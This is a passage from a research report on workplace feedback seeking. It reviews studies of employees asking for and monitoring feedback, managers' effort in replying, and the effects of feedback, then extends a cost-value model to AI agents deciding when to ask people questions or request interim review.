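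One of the Western studies, *Self-Regulation of Creativity at Work* (De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Buyens, 2011), covered 456 pairs of employees and supervisors in four consulting firms. The employees reported how often they asked for feedback from supervisors, close colleagues, people in other departments and people outside the firm, and how often they watched for signs of how they were doing. Their supervisors rated how creative they were, for example by judging whether an employee came up with creative solutions to problems.

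Employees who asked for feedback more across these four groups received higher creativity ratings. In the working-paper version of *From trait and context to creativity at work* (De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Buyens, 2008), someone one standard deviation above average in asking scored .15 standard deviations higher on creativity, after adjustment for differences such as age and job tenure. The corresponding difference for watching was .06, which could be chance. Adding asking to the statistical model explained another 3% of the variation in creativity.

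This result is much smaller than .409, but it is more trustworthy than most in the 2020 innovation average because it used separate raters. It still doesn't show that asking for feedback made people more creative. Employees who preferred to solve problems in new ways, and those who felt that their firm supported creativity, asked for more feedback and received higher creativity ratings. The link between asking and creativity remained after controlling for both factors, but other differences between people could also raise both asking and creativity ratings.

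The study also raises the possibility that asking helps employees promote their ideas. An employee who asks a supervisor about five ideas would probably get a higher creativity rating than a colleague who had the same five but mentioned none of them, because the supervisor would know about the first employee's ideas.

*Do you value or worry about feedback?* (Sung and Choi, 2021) studied 194 employees in 76 Korean work teams. Supervisors again rated their creativity. Creativity correlated .19 with asking for feedback and .15 with watching for it, and here both correlations were statistically significant. Creativity was highest among employees who often did both. Sung and Choi suggest that the two methods complement each other, because people show reactions they wouldn't put into words.

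Asking for feedback and watching for it could plausibly work especially well together, since a colleague may call an idea "interesting" while looking at the clock. But people who did both would also perform best if each helped a little on its own. Evidence for a special combination would have to show a benefit greater than the sum of the two, and the model's terms for curved effects of asking and watching met only a lenient standard of significance.

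For radical creativity, asking a wider variety of people for feedback may matter more than asking often. Sung and Choi describe a 2020 study in which employees who asked more often made more incremental improvements, the small changes that make an existing method work better. Employees who asked a wider variety of people had more radical ideas, which replace the method altogether. *Disparate cognitive pathways towards incremental and radical creativity* (Yu and Choi, 2022) reports a field study of 239 employees from 95 teams, in which those who sought feedback more often were more flexible in their thinking and more persistent.

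### Satisfaction and relationships

The 2015 meta-analysis found that feedback seeking was more strongly linked to how people feel about work than to how well they do it. Feedback seeking correlated at .27 with job satisfaction across eight studies and 925 people, and the credibility value of .05 suggests that the link is positive in almost all settings. It also correlated at .53 with relationship building, .35 with networking and .34 with general socialising.

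Anseel and colleagues treat building relationships, networking and socialising as things that proactive employees do alongside feedback seeking, not as results of it. They are probably not benefits of feedback, since someone who likes talking to colleagues will do more of each.

Seeking feedback could make employees more satisfied, because those who know where they stand may worry less. But satisfied employees may also find it easier to ask, since they expect a friendly answer. Because only the employee can say how satisfied they are, researchers usually have the same person report both satisfaction and feedback seeking. The correlations in the 2015 paper are largest where this problem is hardest to avoid, so the gap between .27 for satisfaction and .07 for performance may partly reflect who answered the questions. In a 1996 study that Anseel and colleagues cite, newcomers who sought feedback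 were not more satisfied and did not perform better.

### Which comes first

Performance can also affect how much feedback people seek. If people seek more feedback when their work is going badly, the correlation between feedback seeking and performance will understate how much feedback helps them, and could even be negative.

For example, suppose one analyst starts the month writing reports worth 50 points and another starts at 70. The weaker analyst is worried and asks for feedback eight times, while the stronger one asks twice. Each answer improves an analyst's reports by 2 points. By the end of the month, the weaker analyst has reached 66 and the stronger one 74. A survey would show that the analyst who asked more performs worse, even though feedback improved both analysts' reports.

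There is some evidence that people behave this way. In Ashford's 1986 study, employees who thought they were performing badly sought more feedback. In *Effectiveness or efficiency*, Lan and Nie (2025) surveyed 410 Chinese employees in two waves. Those under more pressure to perform thought about work more and sought more feedback, especially where colleagues competed. An employee whose results are slipping is likely to feel such pressure, although pressure is not the same as poor performance.

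Other influences push the correlation up. A manager's favourite can ask for feedback without much fear, and may also get better assignments and more generous ratings. Anseel and colleagues found a correlation of .43 between asking for feedback and the quality of the relationship with the person who gives it. If relationship quality also correlated at .30 with rated performance, asking and performance would correlate at .43 × .30 = .13 even if feedback were useless, which matches the 2015 figure for asking.

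These influences work in opposite directions, so a small correlation is hard to interpret. It may mean that feedback seeking does little, or that it helps a great deal but struggling employees do most of it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that feedback seeking can improve performance, because the two had a correlation of .154 in studies that used separate raters and measured performance later. This is the best evidence in their meta-analysis because it avoids same-source bias, but it doesn't prove that the feedback improved performance, since good performers usually stay good. Suppose performance in January has a correlation of .22 with feedback seeking in January and .70 with performance in June. January's feedback seeking would then have a correlation of .22 × .70 = .154 with June's performance, even if nobody learned anything from the feedback.

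Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring performance both times and seeing who improved. They can also compare each employee's performance with that employee's own average, as Anseel and colleagues recommend. For the two analysts, this comparison would show the benefit that the survey missed.

Newer studies often propose that seeking feedback improves performance indirectly. *The “sense” behind proactive behaviors* (2023) describes a chain in which seeking feedback makes work feel more meaningful, which leads employees to take more initiative and so perform better. The results fitted this chain in two samples, one of them 196 supervisor-subordinate pairs in a large Chinese organisation. But the same correlations could also arise if people who already find their work meaningful seek more feedback because they care how it turns out.

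A randomised experiment would be more convincing. A firm could take analysts who are about to start similar reports and randomly assign a third to ask for feedback halfway through, a third to receive it at the same point without asking, and a third to get none until they finish. Graders who didn't know each analyst's group would then assess the finished reports.

Comparing the analysts who asked for interim feedback with those who got none would show whether asking improves the work. Comparing the analysts who asked with those who received feedback automatically would show whether it matters that the employee asked. If feedback works equally well either way, a manager can schedule a review at the halfway point and spare more nervous employees from having to ask.

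## What happens between asking and improving

Asking for feedback doesn't improve anyone's work by itself. When the analyst hands over the half-finished report, the manager has to work out why the analyst is asking, decide how much time to spend on it, and respond. The analyst then has to understand the answer, believe it and rewrite the report. If any of these steps fails, asking may not improve the report.

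### The steps after a request

In 2015, Anseel and colleagues proposed a process model of these steps to guide future research. The model starts with what the employee wants from feedback, how well they have been performing, and their history with the other person. These influence whether the employee asks for feedback or watches for it, and whether they look for praise or criticism.

The other person then interprets the request and replies. The reply may be prompt or late, considerate or blunt. It may concern the finished result or how the employee did the work, and it may compare the employee with colleagues or with their own earlier efforts. The employee reacts to the reply and may or may not change how they work.

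That last stage builds on the older idea that people must perceive and accept feedback before it can help them. Anseel and colleagues add that how deeply people think about the feedback also matters. An analyst who deletes a chart because the manager disliked it fixes only that report, but working out why the chart was misleading can help the analyst avoid the same mistake in the next one.

Anseel and colleagues found virtually no studies of how people respond to requests for feedback. Researchers had mostly measured how often employees sought feedback and how well they performed, and assumed that useful answers connected the two. In such a study, two analysts who each ask eight times a month get the same score for feedback seeking, even if one's manager reads every draft and the other's says "fine" without looking up.

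### How much effort managers put into a reply

Giving a useful reply takes effort, because the manager has to remember what the employee did, compare it with what the job requires, and explain the difference tactfully. Minnikin, Beck and Shen, in *Why do you ask?*, proposed that managers ration this effort. A manager benefits when an employee improves, so it makes sense to spend more time on someone who seems likely to use the feedback than on someone who seems to want to impress.

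*The Effect of Perceived Feedback-Seeking Motives on Feedback Givers' Effort* (Minnikin, 2020) reports two studies that tested this. In the field study, 174 managers described the last time a subordinate had asked them for feedback and rated the subordinate's likely reasons for asking. Two days later, they rated how much effort they had put into the reply.

Both ratings used five-point scales. Managers reported 0.25 points more effort for each extra point on the wish to improve, and 0.11 points less for each extra point on the wish to impress. The two motives accounted for only about 4% and 2% of the variation in effort, respectively.

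An employee's wish to improve made a clear difference only when the employee also seemed keen to impress. The researchers had expected the opposite, that a manager who suspected an employee of showing off would give them little credit for wanting to improve. Managers apparently put a fair amount of effort into most replies, and cut back when an employee seemed to want little besides looking good.

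These managers rated their own effort from memory, and few people like to admit giving a keen subordinate a careless answer. A manager who did so might also have decided afterwards that the employee was only showing off.

The second study avoided both problems. Its 363 participants, all with experience as managers, had 15 minutes to complete a schedule and a budget and to write feedback for Joe, a graphic designer who had asked about a logo. Joe's email and a note about his past behaviour made him seem more or less eager to improve, and more or less eager to impress. Two raters who didn't know which version each participant had read scored the feedback on five-point scales.

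When Joe seemed eager to improve, his feedback scored 0.18 points higher for quality and 0.24 points higher for considerate delivery. When he seemed eager to impress, quality was 0.20 points lower and delivery was about the same. Feedback quality would therefore be 0.38 points higher if he seemed eager only to improve than if he seemed eager only to impress.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, Joe's apparent motive probably caused these differences, but they are small and only just statistically significant. They may also have a cause other than effort. Minnikin points out that someone who wants to impress seems to be asking for praise, which is easier to write than criticism. Either way, that employee learns less from the answer.

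The study may also understate the effect. The analysis adjusted for the length of each reply, although writing very little is one way of making little effort. The researchers excluded 155 of the original 520 participants for inattention, using criteria that ruled out replies with no opinion of Joe or the logo, which a real manager who wasn't trying might well write.

### When asking pays off

If managers give better answers to people who seem to want to improve, those people should gain more from asking. Lam, Huang and Snape (2007), in *Feedback-seeking behavior and leader-member exchange*, studied 499 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in China. Employees who sought more feedback had better relationships with their supervisors and performed better, but only when the supervisors believed the employees were mainly trying to improve their performance.

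The performance measure was objective, so generous ratings can't explain the result. However, supervisors may give strong performers the benefit of the doubt about their motives, as participants did slightly with the fictional Robert. Supervisors could also be biased against strong performers. Minnikin suggests that a manager may suspect a strong performer of showing off because the work is so good.

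A good relationship with a leader may also make it easier to ask for criticism. *Leader-member exchange and member performance* (Chen, Lam and Zhong, 2007) found that employees' seeking of negative feedback partly explained the link between a good relationship with the leader and better performance. This held for both objective and subjective measures.

*Is more feedback seeking always better?* (2017), a study of 379 teachers in 25 groups, predicted that feedback seeking would be more closely linked to performance among teachers who had weaker relationships with their leader. It predicted the same for groups where these relationships were weaker on average, and for groups where they varied less from member to member. The results supported most of these predictions.

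One likely reason is that leaders give their favourites a lot of feedback without being asked. An analyst who has lunch with the manager every week may already know what the manager thinks of the report, while a colleague who rarely sees the manager has to ask.

This matters for the overall correlation because employees with good relationships also ask more. Suppose two analysts both start the month writing reports worth 60 points. One has a good relationship with the manager, asks eight questions and gains 1 point from each, reaching 68. The other asks two questions and gains 3 points from each, reaching 66. When we compare their final scores, the six extra questions appear to add only 2 points, or a third of a point each, although every question added at least 1.

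### Asking for criticism and asking for praise

What employees ask about may matter as much as how often they ask. *Toward a Goal Orientation–Based Feedback-Seeking Typology* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) divides feedback seeking into four types, according to whether employees look for strengths or weaknesses and whether they look in their own work or their colleagues'. Information about a colleague gives employees something to compare themselves with, though it isn't strictly feedback on their own work.

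The researchers surveyed employees of a machine tool company about all four types of feedback seeking. Three months later, supervisors rated the employees' performance on a seven-point scale. The last column of the table shows how much the rating changed with each extra point of one type of seeking, after adjustment for the other three types and for differences such as age and rank. That column is based on 176 employees, and the correlations are based on 186.

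| What employees looked for | Example | Correlation with performance | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own weaknesses | Asking colleagues where they fall short | .17 | +0.12 |
| Their own strengths | Asking the supervisor what they did well | −.17 | −0.13 |
| Colleagues' strengths | Noticing when the supervisor praises someone | .15 | +0.11 |
| Colleagues' weaknesses | Noticing when the supervisor scolds someone | −.02 | −0.06 |

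Employees who looked for their own weaknesses or their colleagues' strengths received higher ratings, while those who looked for their own strengths received lower ones. The result for those who looked for their colleagues' weaknesses could easily be due to chance.

The opposite results for strengths and weaknesses could help explain why studies of feedback seeking often find little relationship with performance. Employees who asked about their weaknesses also tended to ask about their strengths (r = .68). A questionnaire that measured only how often they sought feedback on their own work would have combined the two. The published figures imply that the combined score in this company would have had a correlation of about −.01 with performance.

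The study doesn't show that asking about weaknesses made anyone better at the job. It didn't measure earlier performance, and people who are already good at their work may find it easier to hear about their faults. Gong and colleagues also suggest that supervisors appreciate employees who try to improve, and support them more. That appreciation could have raised the ratings directly.

In a separate study of 210 shop employees, people who wanted to develop their abilities looked more for their own weaknesses and their colleagues' strengths. They also looked more for their own strengths, which the researchers had not predicted. People who wanted to demonstrate their ability looked more for their own strengths and their colleagues' weaknesses.

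That result helps explain why, in the 2015 meta-analysis, people who wanted to demonstrate their ability sought more feedback despite the risk of looking bad. Much of the feedback they sought may have been praise.

### When feedback makes work worse

Even an employee who gets a full and honest answer may not benefit from it. The best-known evidence comes from Kluger and DeNisi (1996), who pooled 607 results in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. On average, people who received feedback performed 0.41 standard deviations better than those who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback would outperform about 66% of those without it.

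Kluger and DeNisi concluded that sampling error could not explain why more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, and a rough calculation supports this. The 607 results rest on 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, only about 10% of studies that size would show a negative effect by chance.

Whether the feedback was praise or criticism didn't explain the harm either. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that the effect of feedback depends on whether it directs people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are working towards the goal, or to themselves. In their theory, feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self.

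Suppose the manager finds an error in the analyst's report. If the manager says "These percentages add up to 130," the analyst checks the column again. "I expected better from you" makes the analyst wonder whether they are any good, which leaves less attention for the percentages. Praise such as "You're a natural at this" could also distract the analyst, because it isn't about the report and gives them a reputation to worry about.

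Kluger and DeNisi write that feedback is likely to produce large gains when the task is familiar and the feedback helps the person learn how to do it, draws attention to the gap between the work and the goal or to how fast that gap is closing, and does not direct attention to the self. Anthony (2019) reproduces the passage on the website LX Research.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from the machine tool company, where it mattered a great deal whether employees looked for strengths or weaknesses, because Kluger and DeNisi studied the feedback people received, not the feedback they sought. An analyst who asks "What's wrong with section two?" will probably hear about section two, whereas one who asks "Did I do well?" invites a judgment of the analyst. The way people ask might therefore affect whether the answer draws their attention to the work or to themselves, although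 neither study tested this.

The 1996 figures also don't measure how often feedback harms people who asked for it. Someone who chose the moment and the question may be more ready to listen than someone who gets an unexpected comment from a supervisor. But a person may ask because they already worry about their ability, and an answer could make that worry harder to ignore.

### Believing the answer and acting on it

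Managers can make employees more likely to take feedback seriously. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) pooled 24 studies of how employees respond to feedback from supervisors. It grouped the responses into four stages: how employees perceive the feedback, whether they accept it, whether they want to respond to it, and whether they intend to.

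Across all features of the feedback and all four stages, the average correlation was .36. The table shows three of the features. Good-quality feedback is, for example, specific and constructive.

| Feature | Perceive | Accept | Want to respond | Intend to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible supervisor | .56 | .48 | .32 | .25 |
| Good-quality feedback | .59 | .45 | .35 | .22 |
| Positive feedback | .50 | .49 | .16 | .41 |

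Credibility and quality correlate less than half as strongly with the last stage as with the first. Employees tend to think well of specific feedback from a supervisor they trust, but trust and specificity predict less well whether they plan to act on it. An analyst may agree that a report needs a better introduction and still have no time to write one.

Different studies contributed to each column, so the decline could reflect differences in who took part. Two of the studies help check this because they measured early and late responses in the same people. In one, which covered 405 manufacturing employees, a supervisor's credibility correlated .73 with satisfaction with the feedback but only .36 with motivation to use it.

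In the other study, of 128 bank employees, the correlation for specific feedback fell from .51 with perceived accuracy to .30 with the intention to respond, and the correlation for positive feedback fell from .50 to .16. The correlation for source credibility was .36 with perceived accuracy and .39 with the intention to respond. The decline therefore seems real for some features of feedback, but a credible source may keep its influence for longer.

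Acceptance is a poor measure of success because people readily accept praise, which often gives them nothing to change. The pooled correlation between positive feedback and the intention to respond is .41, higher than the bank result, but it comes from only two studies with a total of 214 people.

Similarity between the supervisor and the employee, including shared gender or race, had little relation to whether the employee accepted feedback. The average correlation was −.04, and the confidence interval included zero.

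Zyberaj reports a total of 595,950 participants in this meta-analysis but lists 598,003 for a single survey of US federal employees, so at least one figure must be wrong. Leaving out that survey did not change the overall correlation of .36, which depends on two dozen studies of mostly ordinary size rather than on the large total.

A more serious problem is that most of the studies relied on questionnaires, in which employees who like their supervisor may rate everything favourably. The studies also measured only what employees intended to do. The analyst who intends to rewrite the introduction may never do it, and the studies did not follow people long enough to find out.

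### Why the link with performance is so small

Each step between asking and improving weakens the connection between the two. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the beginning and the end is the product of the correlations in between. Suppose there are four links:

- Employees who ask more get more useful answers.
- Those who get more useful answers accept more of them.
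- Those who accept more advice change their work more.
- Those who change their work more perform better.

Suppose each of these correlations is .6, which would be high for this field. Asking would then correlate with performance at only .6 × .6 × .6 × .6 = .13, which is within the range of .05 to .20 that seems reasonable for performance as other people judge it. If each correlation were .5, the result would be .06.

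Some requests could also lead to worse work, for instance when an employee seeks only praise or gets an answer that makes them doubt themselves. These cases would lower the average further, so a small correlation is compatible with large benefits for employees who ask a good question, get a careful answer and use it.

A correlation of .13 is also compatible with feedback being nearly useless. Three links of .8 and one of .25 would also produce it, and any of the four could be the weak one. To find out which, researchers could follow individual requests and record what the employee asked, what the manager replied, whether the employee agreed and what the employee changed. Independent graders could then compare the work before and after without knowing which version was which.

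The answer would affect what a firm should do. In the last example, doubling the weakest link from .25 to .5 would double the overall correlation to .26, while raising one of the .8 links to 1 would only bring it to .16. If managers are answering "fine" without reading the draft, encouraging employees to ask more often will mostly produce more unread drafts.

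## The costs and value of feedback for an AI agent

An AI agent with a half-finished report has much the same choice as the analyst. It can show the draft to the person who assigned the work, look for clues in old emails and earlier reports, or carry on. The cost-value model describes this choice too, but most of the costs are different for an agent.

| Part of the model | For an employee | For an AI agent |
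|---|---|---|
| Instrumental value | A correction improves the work | The same |
| Effort cost | Mostly the employee's own time | Mostly the other person's attention, plus delay |
| Image cost | Asking may look incompetent | No evident counterpart in the decision itself |
| Ego cost | Bad news hurts | No evident counterpart in the decision itself |
| Inference cost | Misreading people's behaviour | Misreading records or guessing wrongly |

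### What an answer is worth

The instrumental value of feedback carries over to agents almost unchanged, since uncertainty and high stakes make an answer more useful to them too. But while an analyst who learns in the first week that the manager hates pie charts will remember it for years, an agent may start its next task without that knowledge unless someone saves it in the agent's instructions. Once saved, it can help every copy of the agent that reads those instructions.

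Agents seem to ask more when they have more reason to be unsure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Studies of employees show no such clear pattern. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

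### Who pays for the question

An employee who asks for feedback bears most of the costs, but when an AI agent asks, most of the costs fall on the person who answers. The agent can write a question in seconds, while the person has to stop what they are doing, remember the task, read the draft and reply. The agent may also have to wait, so a 40-minute task could take an hour and 40 minutes if the person is at lunch for an hour.

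This difference probably changes which mistake is more likely. Employees bear costs that don't matter to the firm, so they may ask less than the firm wants. An agent that ignored the other person's time would ask whenever an answer had any value, so designers have to make agents take that time into account.

A person who runs several agents has less attention for each. If five agents stop with a question at the same time, four have to wait. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Over one week, about two-thirds of users in organisations, and a similar share of individual users, never had two agents working at once. In the group that ran agents in parallel most, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point.

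### Why image and ego may drop out

An agent could ask for feedback whenever the expected improvement in the task is worth more than the person's time and the delay. Looking unsure or getting a harsh answer doesn't make the report worse, so the agent wouldn't count either as a reason not to ask. The analyst in the earlier example neither asked for feedback nor watched for it when the draft had probably gone wrong. An agent following this rule would be more likely to ask in that situation, because a correction is more valuable when an error is likely.

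This argument is about how an agent should decide, and real agents may decide differently. They learn their habits partly from human writing and from people's judgements of their answers. If those people prefer answers that sound confident, training could make an agent reluctant to ask, much as embarrassment makes an employee reluctant. Developers can also train agents to ask more, as Anthropic does when it trains its models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks.

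People also form opinions of agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value of Information* that an agent that asks too often may frustrate users and erode their trust. Designers have good reason to count this as a cost, because frustrated users may stop reading the questions or switch to another product. It resembles image cost but comes mainly from the burden of many questions, not from what a single question reveals about the agent.

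### Searching instead of asking

An agent can often look for an answer without bothering anyone. This resembles monitoring and carries a similar risk of wrong inference. Suppose the agent writing about cancelled subscriptions finds last year's report, which has a chart for every region, and makes the same charts. If the manager complained about those charts in a meeting that nobody recorded, the agent has followed the wrong example.

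Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses this risk. It advises the model to infer what a person plausibly wants without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Searching records also tends to produce a different kind of information from watching people. An analyst who sees a manager frown at a draft gets appraisal information, which is about the analyst's own work. Old emails and reports mostly contain referent information, which is about what the job requires, so an agent can search every record in the company and still not learn whether anyone likes the report it has just written.

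### When a question is worth the user's effort

Dong and colleagues turned the comparison of value and cost into a rule that an agent can calculate. The agent first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then works out how well its best action would turn out, on average, if it acted now. Next, it considers each possible answer to a question and works out how well it could do after hearing that answer. The average improvement is the value of information:

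value of information = expected result after asking − expected result of acting now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost to the user. If no question's value exceeds its cost, the agent stops asking and acts.

For example, suppose an agent booking a flight thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants to leave in the morning and a 40% chance that they want to leave in the evening. The right flight is worth 10 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking the morning flight now earns 6 points on average, while asking first guarantees 10, so asking is worth 4 points. If the agent were 95% sure, asking would be worth only 0.5 points. But if the right flight were worth 100 points, asking would be worth 5 points even at 95% certainty. An agent that asks only when its confidence falls below a fixed level would not account for this difference in stakes.

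The researchers tested the rule with two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models estimated the probabilities and imagined the possible answers themselves. There were four tasks:

- Guess which of 100 animals someone has in mind by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct guess earns 1 point.
- Diagnose which of 15 conditions a patient has. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points.
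- Predict which of three flights a traveller will prefer, after seeing five of their earlier choices.
- Buy a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers have removed details such as size and colour from the request.

Without asking anything, GPT-4.1 identified 1% of the animals and 6% of the conditions. With the rule set for a low cost per question, it identified 76% of the animals after an average of about 12 questions, and 78% of the conditions after about 8. On the flight task, it asked 1.5 questions on average and chose as well as an agent that always asked four.

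Two games show how the stakes affect when an agent using the rule stops asking questions. In the diagnosis game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there with the wrong answer, but the agent using the rule asked more questions and reached the correct one, constipation. In the animal game, the agent using the rule stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident of its correct guess, an alpaca. An agent using the threshold would have needed 17 questions. These two examples were chosen to illustrate the rule, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

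Dong and colleagues also compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided informally when to stop, or used a confidence threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold. The table gives Gemini's combined scores on the animal and medical tasks, after subtracting the cost of the questions.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
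|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The rule won at the three lower costs, by up to 1.36 points, and lost at the two higher ones. At the highest cost, it did worse than never asking. An agent that correctly judged how much answers would help would not do worse than that on average, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost. Gemini therefore probably overestimated the value of the answers.

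Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their detailed tables show it slightly behind in three of 12 comparisons, so the count of 18 presumably treats small shortfalls as ties. Even so, the rule did about as well as the best alternative in most conditions, without being tuned for each task.

The researchers chose the cost of a question instead of measuring how much questions bothered real users. They also gave every question the same cost, although the tenth is probably more annoying than the first. Because the agents worked with predefined questions, the experiments are better evidence about when to ask than about how to think of a good question.

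### Several agents and one person

Dong and colleagues' agent has one user, who answers at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied several agents that share one busy person. Each agent's task is missing a fact, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search the records for the fact or do a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

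The model has four costs. The first is for delay and applies in every period that a task remains unfinished. The second is for the computing and tools used in each search. The third is for interrupting the person with a question, and the fourth is for the time the person takes to answer. The last two are separate because an agent that withdraws its question before the person answers incurs the third cost but not the fourth.

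Searching gets less promising with every failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, α the probability that one search finds it if it is there, and k the number of searches that have already failed. The probability that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p = 0.3 and α = 0.8, then on average the records contain the fact in 30 of 100 such tasks. The first search finds it in 24, a success rate of .24. Of the 76 tasks left, only 6 have the fact in the records, and a second search finds it in 4.8 of those, a rate of 4.8 ÷ 76 = .063. A third search finds it in 0.96 of the remaining 71.2 tasks, a rate of .013. An agent that has failed twice should therefore strongly suspect that the records don't contain the fact.

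How many failed searches an agent should accept depends on what a successful one would save. Suppose the agent has sent its question and has no other work to do. Finding the fact itself would save the cost of an answer and of the expected wait. If an answer costs 0.5, delay costs 1 per period and the person is free a quarter of the time, the expected wait is four periods and the total saving is 4.5. The first search is then worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, the second 0.28 and the third 0.06. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should stop after two failures and wait. If it costs 1.5, the agent shouldn't search.

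Other work can make it better to ask sooner. This may seem odd, since an agent with plenty to do is in less of a hurry for an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the person is free half the time, the records contain the fact half the time, and one search settles whether they do. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, a submission and an answer each cost 1. Working through the example gives these expected total costs:

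| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise sit idle. The agent with other work should ask first, because the answer may arrive while it is working, whereas searching would hold up that work. The gain here is tiny, but the change raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask, because an agent that asks more may be making better use of its time.

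Sharing a person also changes which question the person should answer first. Suppose one agent has an urgent question that the records would probably answer, and another has a less urgent question that the records probably wouldn't answer. With only these two agents, the person should take the urgent question. If a third agent needs an answer that only the person can give, it may be better for the person to answer the second agent while the first searches the records. That search will probably succeed, leaving the person free to help the third agent. No fixed ranking of the questions can produce both decisions.

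Wang and colleagues therefore designed a rule that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, and its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. This cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and never searching, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking.

They also had a language model carry out four purchasing tasks at a time, with p = 0.3 and α = 0.8. A script that returned the correct answer played the role of the person. The table gives the average cost over ten sets of tasks in each setting.

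| Person free | Cost of a search | Coordinated rule | Each agent for itself | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination mattered most when the person was rarely free and the search cost was high. Each agent judged that the benefit to itself didn't justify a search cost of 1.5, so all four asked. Under the coordinated rule, they searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set, because a successful search also shortened the queue for the others. The average saving was 11.2%, but it varied so much between sets that, with only ten sets, it could be due to chance. The mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more believable.

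The person's availability had a much larger effect than the choice between the better rules. Even with the coordinated rule, costs were two and a half to three times as high when the person was free only a quarter of the time.

This model leaves out inference cost. It assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. In the purchasing test, the documents included outdated versions and drafts, but the language model recognised all 91 searches that had found the right fact and rejected all 276 that hadn't. Wang and colleagues note that they designed the documents to make this possible. Company records may be harder to judge, especially if nobody has marked the outdated versions.

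### From missing facts to unfinished work

In both models, the agent knows which fact it is missing, such as the delivery date or the preferred flight. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may not notice that anything is missing, and someone has to look at its work to see the mistake. Agents seem to ask for this kind of review less often. Anthropic lists five common reasons why Claude Code stops, and none of them is to get a judgement on a partial draft. The reasons include offering a choice of approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for passwords or access (12%).

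A simple calculation, devised for this report with invented numbers, can extend the reasoning to interim feedback. Suppose a task takes an agent T hours, and the agent has a probability p of misunderstanding it at the start. Someone notices the error at the end, and the agent then has to start again.

A person could also review the work at hour t. Early on there is little to see, so suppose the chance of spotting the error is t/T, which is 10% after a tenth of the work and 50% halfway through. Spotting it saves the remaining T − t hours, which the agent would otherwise spend on work it later discards.

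expected saving = p × (t/T) × (T − t)

For a ten-hour task with a 20% chance of going wrong, this gives:

| Time of review | Chance of spotting an error | Hours saved if spotted | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 9 | 11 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 25% | 7.5 | 22.5 minutes |
| 5 hours | 50% | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 7.5 hours | 75% | 2.5 | 22.5 minutes |
| 9 hours | 90% | 1 | 11 minutes |

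A later review is more likely to catch the error but saves less work. The best time is halfway through, when the expected saving is pT/4, or 30 minutes in this example. If an hour of the reviewer's time is worth the same as an hour of the agent's, a review that takes longer than 30 minutes isn't worthwhile.

An hour of the agent's time is often not worth the same as an hour of a reviewer's. If nobody is waiting for the report and the reviewer's hour is worth six of the agent's, the review has to take less than five minutes to be worthwhile. If a whole team is waiting, an hour of delay may be much worse than using an hour of one reviewer's time.

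*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a finished draft. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%. For a 27-minute review halfway through the ten-hour task, the threshold is 18%, four times as high, because the review catches only half of the errors and saves only half of the work.

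The same paper describes a test that gave AI reviewers these costs and an error rate. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and they switched from one to the other near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where the two choices cost nearly the same, 54% checked every line. This suggests that an AI system can weigh such costs when someone states them, but the error rate is rarely known in a real task.

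Each additional review saves less time than the one before. The formula also fits a task where one mistake is equally likely to happen at any time, a reviewer sees any mistake already made, and the agent redoes only the work after it. In the example, with evenly spaced reviews, one review saves 30 minutes, two save 40 and three save 45. The second review is therefore worth adding only if it takes less than ten minutes, and the third only if it takes less than five.

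### When halfway is the wrong time

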